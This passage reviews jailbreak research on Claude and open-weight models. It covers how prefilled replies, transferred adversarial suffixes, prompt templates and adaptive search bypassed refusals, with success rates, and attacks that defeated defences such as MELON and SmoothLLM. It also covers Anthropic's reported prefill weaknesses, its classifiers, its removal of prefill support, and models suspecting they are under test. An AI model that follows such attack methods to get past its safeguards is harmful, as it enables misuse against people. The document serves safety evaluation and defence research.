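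The position of the template mattered too. On Haiku, one attempt with the suffix worked on 68% of requests when the rules were in the system prompt, but on only 4% when everything was in the user's message. On Claude 3 Sonnet, putting everything in the user's message was, if anything, more effective (86% against 70%).

The borrowed suffix never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, in either position. Prefilling succeeded on both, although the result for Claude 2.1 depends on replies that GPT-4 probably misjudged. Opus is the clearest case of prefilling working where the team's other methods failed. But this doesn't show that Opus was immune to suffixes. The team had optimised this one for GPT-4, and might well have found another that worked on Opus if they had had access to its logprobs.

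### Prefilling and search on the same open-weight models

The EPFL team tested both attacks only on Claude, where random search was at a disadvantage because it had to be run on a different company's model before transferring the suffixes to Claude. They reported no prefilling results for Llama or Gemma, where they could have run both attacks directly. Their results therefore can't show which attack is stronger when an attacker can use either one directly.

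*Sockpuppetting* (2026) compared prefilling with GCG, the gradient-based search, on three open-weight models. In the published version, at least one of three simple prefills worked on 99% of requests to Qwen3-8B, 90% to Llama-3.1-8B and 22% to Gemma-7B. Prefilling beat the researchers' own run of GCG by as much as 82%. However, GCG is a weaker attack than the EPFL random search, at least on Llama-2.

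Prefilling's 22% success rate on Gemma suggests that it is not always the stronger attack, because random search with the EPFL template reached 100% on Gemma-7B. The requests and judges were different, and the template explains some of the search result, since it worked on 20% of requests without any search, but the gap is still large. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the gap is smaller but in the same direction. The plain prefills that Qi and colleagues tried worked about half the time, while the full EPFL search worked every time.

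An attacker who controls the whole prompt can also combine a prefill with an optimised suffix. *Sockpuppetting* found that placing the suffix in the assistant's part of the conversation, where a prefill would go, could make GCG more effective.

### The case for adaptive evaluation

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of attacks, even a large one, can make a model look much safer than it is. A test using only their template and their GPT-4 suffix would have given Opus a perfect safety score, but anyone who read Anthropic's documentation could have found the prefilling attack, which worked on every request. R2D2 would have looked nearly as safe if no one had changed the template.

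They also argued that testers should look for weaknesses specific to each model, including those created by its API. Logprobs let attackers use random search on GPT-4, and prefilling let them attack Claude directly. Withholding logprobs gave Claude some protection, but the transferred suffix got around it on three models. Removing a feature can be more effective. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's API has rejected any request that contains a prefilled reply, according to Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro. This blocks the prefilling attack but doesn't change how the model would behave after an agreeable opening, so an attacker who can get such an opening another way may still benefit.

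The strongest support for adaptive testing came in October 2025 from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose a method to suit each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Adapted attacks had a success rate above 95% against two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. The team checked the successes by hand, which removes much of the doubt about automatic judges.

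One of their tests helps to separate the effect of tailoring an attack to a defence from the effect of search effort. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. A search attack given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time, and one given that information succeeded 95% of the time. Knowledge of the defence helped, but most of the success came from a strong general search. Papers in this literature often use "adaptive" to mean both tailoring and effort, and they seldom measure the two separately.

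Automated search also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selection of the test scenarios, Nasr and colleagues had a 69% success rate with search, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively reached 100%. The EPFL results fit this pattern, since people wrote the templates and noticed that Claude accepted prefills.

Testing a defence with old attack prompts can be especially misleading. The *JailbreakBench* researchers took prompts from the EPFL search that worked on 90% of requests to Llama-2 and tried them against SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The success rate fell to 0% on Llama-2, but only from 78% to 56% on GPT-4. The researchers treat such figures as lower bounds on the attack's success, because the search had never run against the defended model. By 2026 this view was common among people who test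 defences, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, citing the EPFL study among others.

Adaptive tests are poor at ranking attacks or models, though. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that rephrases the request and one that wraps it in layers of fiction. Rephrasing led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies and the other attack only one, but trailed by 50 points when both could use at most five. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise varied the template, the method and the number of attempts from model to model, so two scores of 100% are little evidence of which model is safer. Ranking models requires running the same attacks with the same budget on each one, as fixed suites do. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommended using both adaptive and fixed tests.

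Their attack has become a standard test. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, used the logprob search as one of its baseline attacks on seven open-weight models. The search automatically fits a new suffix to each model, but somebody still has to adapt the template. On R2D2, the search with the standard template reached only a 12% success rate, so a low score with that template is weak evidence that a model is robust.

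## Reception by researchers and by Anthropic

In March 2026 Paper Digest, a site that ranks research papers, placed the EPFL paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues tenth among the most influential papers from ICLR 2025. The ranking is weak evidence of quality, but it is consistent with later studies' use of the team's attacks as standard tests.

According to EPFL's news item *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (December 2024), the research also informed Google DeepMind's development of its Gemini 1.5 models, and Google acknowledged this in its technical report. Andriushchenko described the use more narrowly, saying that Google had used the findings to evaluate its models, which it could have done without changing them afterwards. EPFL did not say which attack Google used. The team had tried prefilling only on Claude, so Google may well have used the prompt template or the random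 search instead.

Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most earlier work on prefilling had covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill. Their tests showed that prefilling still worked on many open-weight models. Anthropic can switch prefilling off because it runs its own models, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, since whoever runs the model decides what text it continues.

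### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, thirteen months after the EPFL preprint. The card reports on tests that Anthropic ran before releasing the models and has a short section on prefilling. Anthropic found in several evaluations that prefilling was "sometimes effective" at getting harmful behaviour from the model. People using the Claude chat app could not write the start of a reply, but developers still could through the API.

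A dedicated internal test had shown that the weakness was "quite serious" in an early training snapshot of Opus 4. Anthropic then applied mitigations aimed at prefilling, which left the model only slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors. The section gives no success rates and doesn't describe the mitigations, so outsiders can't tell whether they resembled the training on interrupted harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had proposed. Anthropic also didn't specify which earlier models it used for comparison. "Slightly worse" would not be a reassuring result if they included Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the EPFL attack had worked for every request.

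In the card's example, a user asked for help making explosives, Claude refused, and the user became combative. The attacker then wrote the start of Claude's next reply, in which Claude conceded that it should have been more helpful and began to answer. Claude continued with several paragraphs of detailed advice. The attacker's text included the start of the answer as well as the agreement, like the longer openings that Vega and colleagues had tried on Llama-2 in 2023. It also overrode a refusal earlier in the conversation. Anthropic said the model kept going to stay consistent with the text it had been given, an explanation close to what researchers mean by shallow alignment.

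By this time Anthropic was also using prefilling to test models. It had built automated auditors, versions of Claude that question another model and look for bad behaviour, and it let them write the start of the other model's reply or private reasoning. For this work it mostly used a version of Claude without safety training, partly because other models would not readily write harmful prefills.

### Safeguards outside the model

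Anthropic called the weakness concerning but argued that it did not undermine the company's most important protections, because those include safeguards separate from the model's behaviour. Those protections are the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment and security measures, which Anthropic applied to Opus 4 as a precaution. They focus on biological weapons and include classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content and can block it.

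For biological weapons, this is a good argument. A classifier that recognises dangerous instructions can block them whether Claude or an attacker wrote the first sentence. When Anthropic repeated its biology tests with the ASL-3 safeguards running, the safeguards blocked every harmful reply. But those tests used simple requests, so they don't show how well the safeguards would work against a prefill combined with an attempt to disguise the content.

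On other subjects the safeguards did much less. Across all the harmful requests in the same tests, Opus 4's share of harmful replies fell from 1.57% to 1.24% with the safeguards, so about four-fifths of the harmful replies remained. For fraud, hacking and most other harms, the main protection was still the model's refusals, which a prefilling attack defeats. The same was probably true of the explosives in Anthropic's example.

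The argument also did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the less demanding ASL-2 standard after concluding that the model was not capable enough in the relevant areas to need a stricter one. That conclusion may have been right about catastrophic risks, but Sonnet 4 could still help with lesser crimes, and developers could prefill its replies too.

Anthropic has since extended this approach to more subjects. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes new classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or build competing ones. When a classifier is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers instead. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. These additions strengthen the 2025 argument, since protection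 against more of the serious risks no longer depends on refusals alone. However, the new classifiers do not cover fraud or many of the other requests used in jailbreak studies.

### The end of prefilling on new models

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. A footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026) states that developers could no longer supply an incomplete reply through the public API, although they could with earlier models. The restriction was still in place in September. Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that requests containing a prefill return an error.

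Neither the footnote nor the guide's entry on prefilling gives a reason for the removal, and no known source ties it to the EPFL paper. Safety is a plausible motive, because Anthropic had been treating prefilling as a route to misuse since at least May 2025. But the company was also changing how its models produce replies. Opus 4.6 introduced a mode in which the model decides how long to reason before it answers, which is hard to combine with a reply that a developer has already started. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped letting developers force the model to call a particular tool, another way of controlling its response. The removal came 22 months after the preprint, too late to be an emergency response.

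The change affected developers who used prefills for ordinary purposes such as formatting. *Model Migration Guide*, which covers the move to Claude 4.6, recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. Instructions are less reliable than a prefill for this, since the model may still add an introduction before the data. The guide lists the output_config.format setting as the most common replacement. The developer specifies a format, and the API enforces it throughout the reply. For JSON this is better than a prefill, which fixed only the opening characters.

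On the Fable models, that replacement is not available to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, so they have to rely on instructions. Anthropic also provides a migration tool in Claude Code, its coding assistant, which replaces prefills throughout a developer's code and lists what still needs checking by hand.

The new models reject any request in which the last message comes from Claude, and this also affected people who had never meant to prefill anything, because some programs send such conversations by accident. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a toolkit for building AI agents, the change had caused silent failures and malformed requests. Agno's fix, released in April 2026, adds a user message to the end of such conversations. In a forum post whose title begins with *Bug*, a user of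 Google's Antigravity coding tool described sessions that ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. The user had spent 130 credits and got nothing useful back. Two reports can't show how common these failures were, but they do show that the change caused problems beyond having to rewrite a few prompts.

### Tests since the removal

Since February 2026, Anthropic's published prefilling scores have measured full-turn prefilling rather than the 2024 technique, which Anthropic calls partial-turn prefilling. In a full-turn attack, the attacker invents complete earlier replies in which Claude appears to have behaved harmfully, then sends a new message. Claude writes the next reply from its first word, so it can still open with a refusal. Anthropic describes the partial-turn attack as the more powerful of the two.

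Full-turn prefilling can still be harmful. In an extreme version, many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long conversation with invented examples of harmful behaviour before making a new request. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice in one such test, nearly the same rate as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The newer results come from an automated audit in which one AI model tries to get Claude to misbehave in simulated scenarios, and may insert replies in Claude's voice, while another model scores the conversations. In about 2,400 such investigations, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable to full-turn prefilling than Opus 4.5.

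In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, based on about 2,900 investigations. Sonnet 5 was also more willing to follow harmful system prompts, although it resisted misuse better overall. Anthropic described the regressions as minor and the behaviour as still rare.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reported better results. In about 3,200 investigations, the company found no significant regression on any of its misuse measures, including full-turn prefilling, and Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reported that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That measure covers far more than prefilling, so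 the result is only weak evidence of whether resistance to prefilling had changed.

These results can't reliably be combined into a trend, because each one compares a new model with older models in the same audit, and Anthropic keeps changing the audit. The number of scenario descriptions grew from about 770 for Opus 4.6 to about 1,600 for Opus 5, and the models used as investigator and judge also changed. Anthropic warned that its Sonnet 5 results could not be compared with its earlier results for Mythos 5 because it had changed the investigator. The scores are also averages over very different scenarios, so a low average could hide a few kinds of request on which the attack usually works.

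The results are also harder to interpret because Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested. Sonnet 5 speculated that it was in a test in about 6% of the audit conversations. In one, the investigator had used a prefill to place the model in a story about a rogue AI, and Sonnet 5 reasoned that this was obviously a test of whether it would continue to comply. A model that recognises an invented reply as part of a test may refuse for that reason, and might respond differently to a real attacker who set the scene more convincingly. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour, but considered it a trend worth watching closely.

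None of these tests shows whether the newer models would resist the 2024 attack. Rejecting prefills does protect against it, but the model itself may be just as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

Anthropic could measure this directly, because its investigator can still write partial replies for Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept this ability mainly because it helps a little in getting the model to describe itself. But the company tells the scoring model to disregard most of the harmful behaviour that follows a partial prefill, reasoning that the public can no longer use the technique. That makes sense for estimating how much harm customers could do today, but it means the published scores leave out the weakness that the EPFL team exploited.

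The weakness would matter again if someone stole the model's weights, since the thief could prefill its replies freely. It could also matter if some customers have special access. Anthropic says that partial-turn prefilling is "not generally available to external users" on Opus 4.6 and later models, which does not rule out exceptions. The restriction does not apply to older models, so developers could keep prefilling those for as long as Anthropic offered them.

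The removal of prefilling also made independent testing harder. In 2024, three academics with API access could measure how Claude continued a response that began by agreeing to the request, and other researchers could repeat their work. Outsiders can't run that test through the public API on Claude 4.6 and later models.
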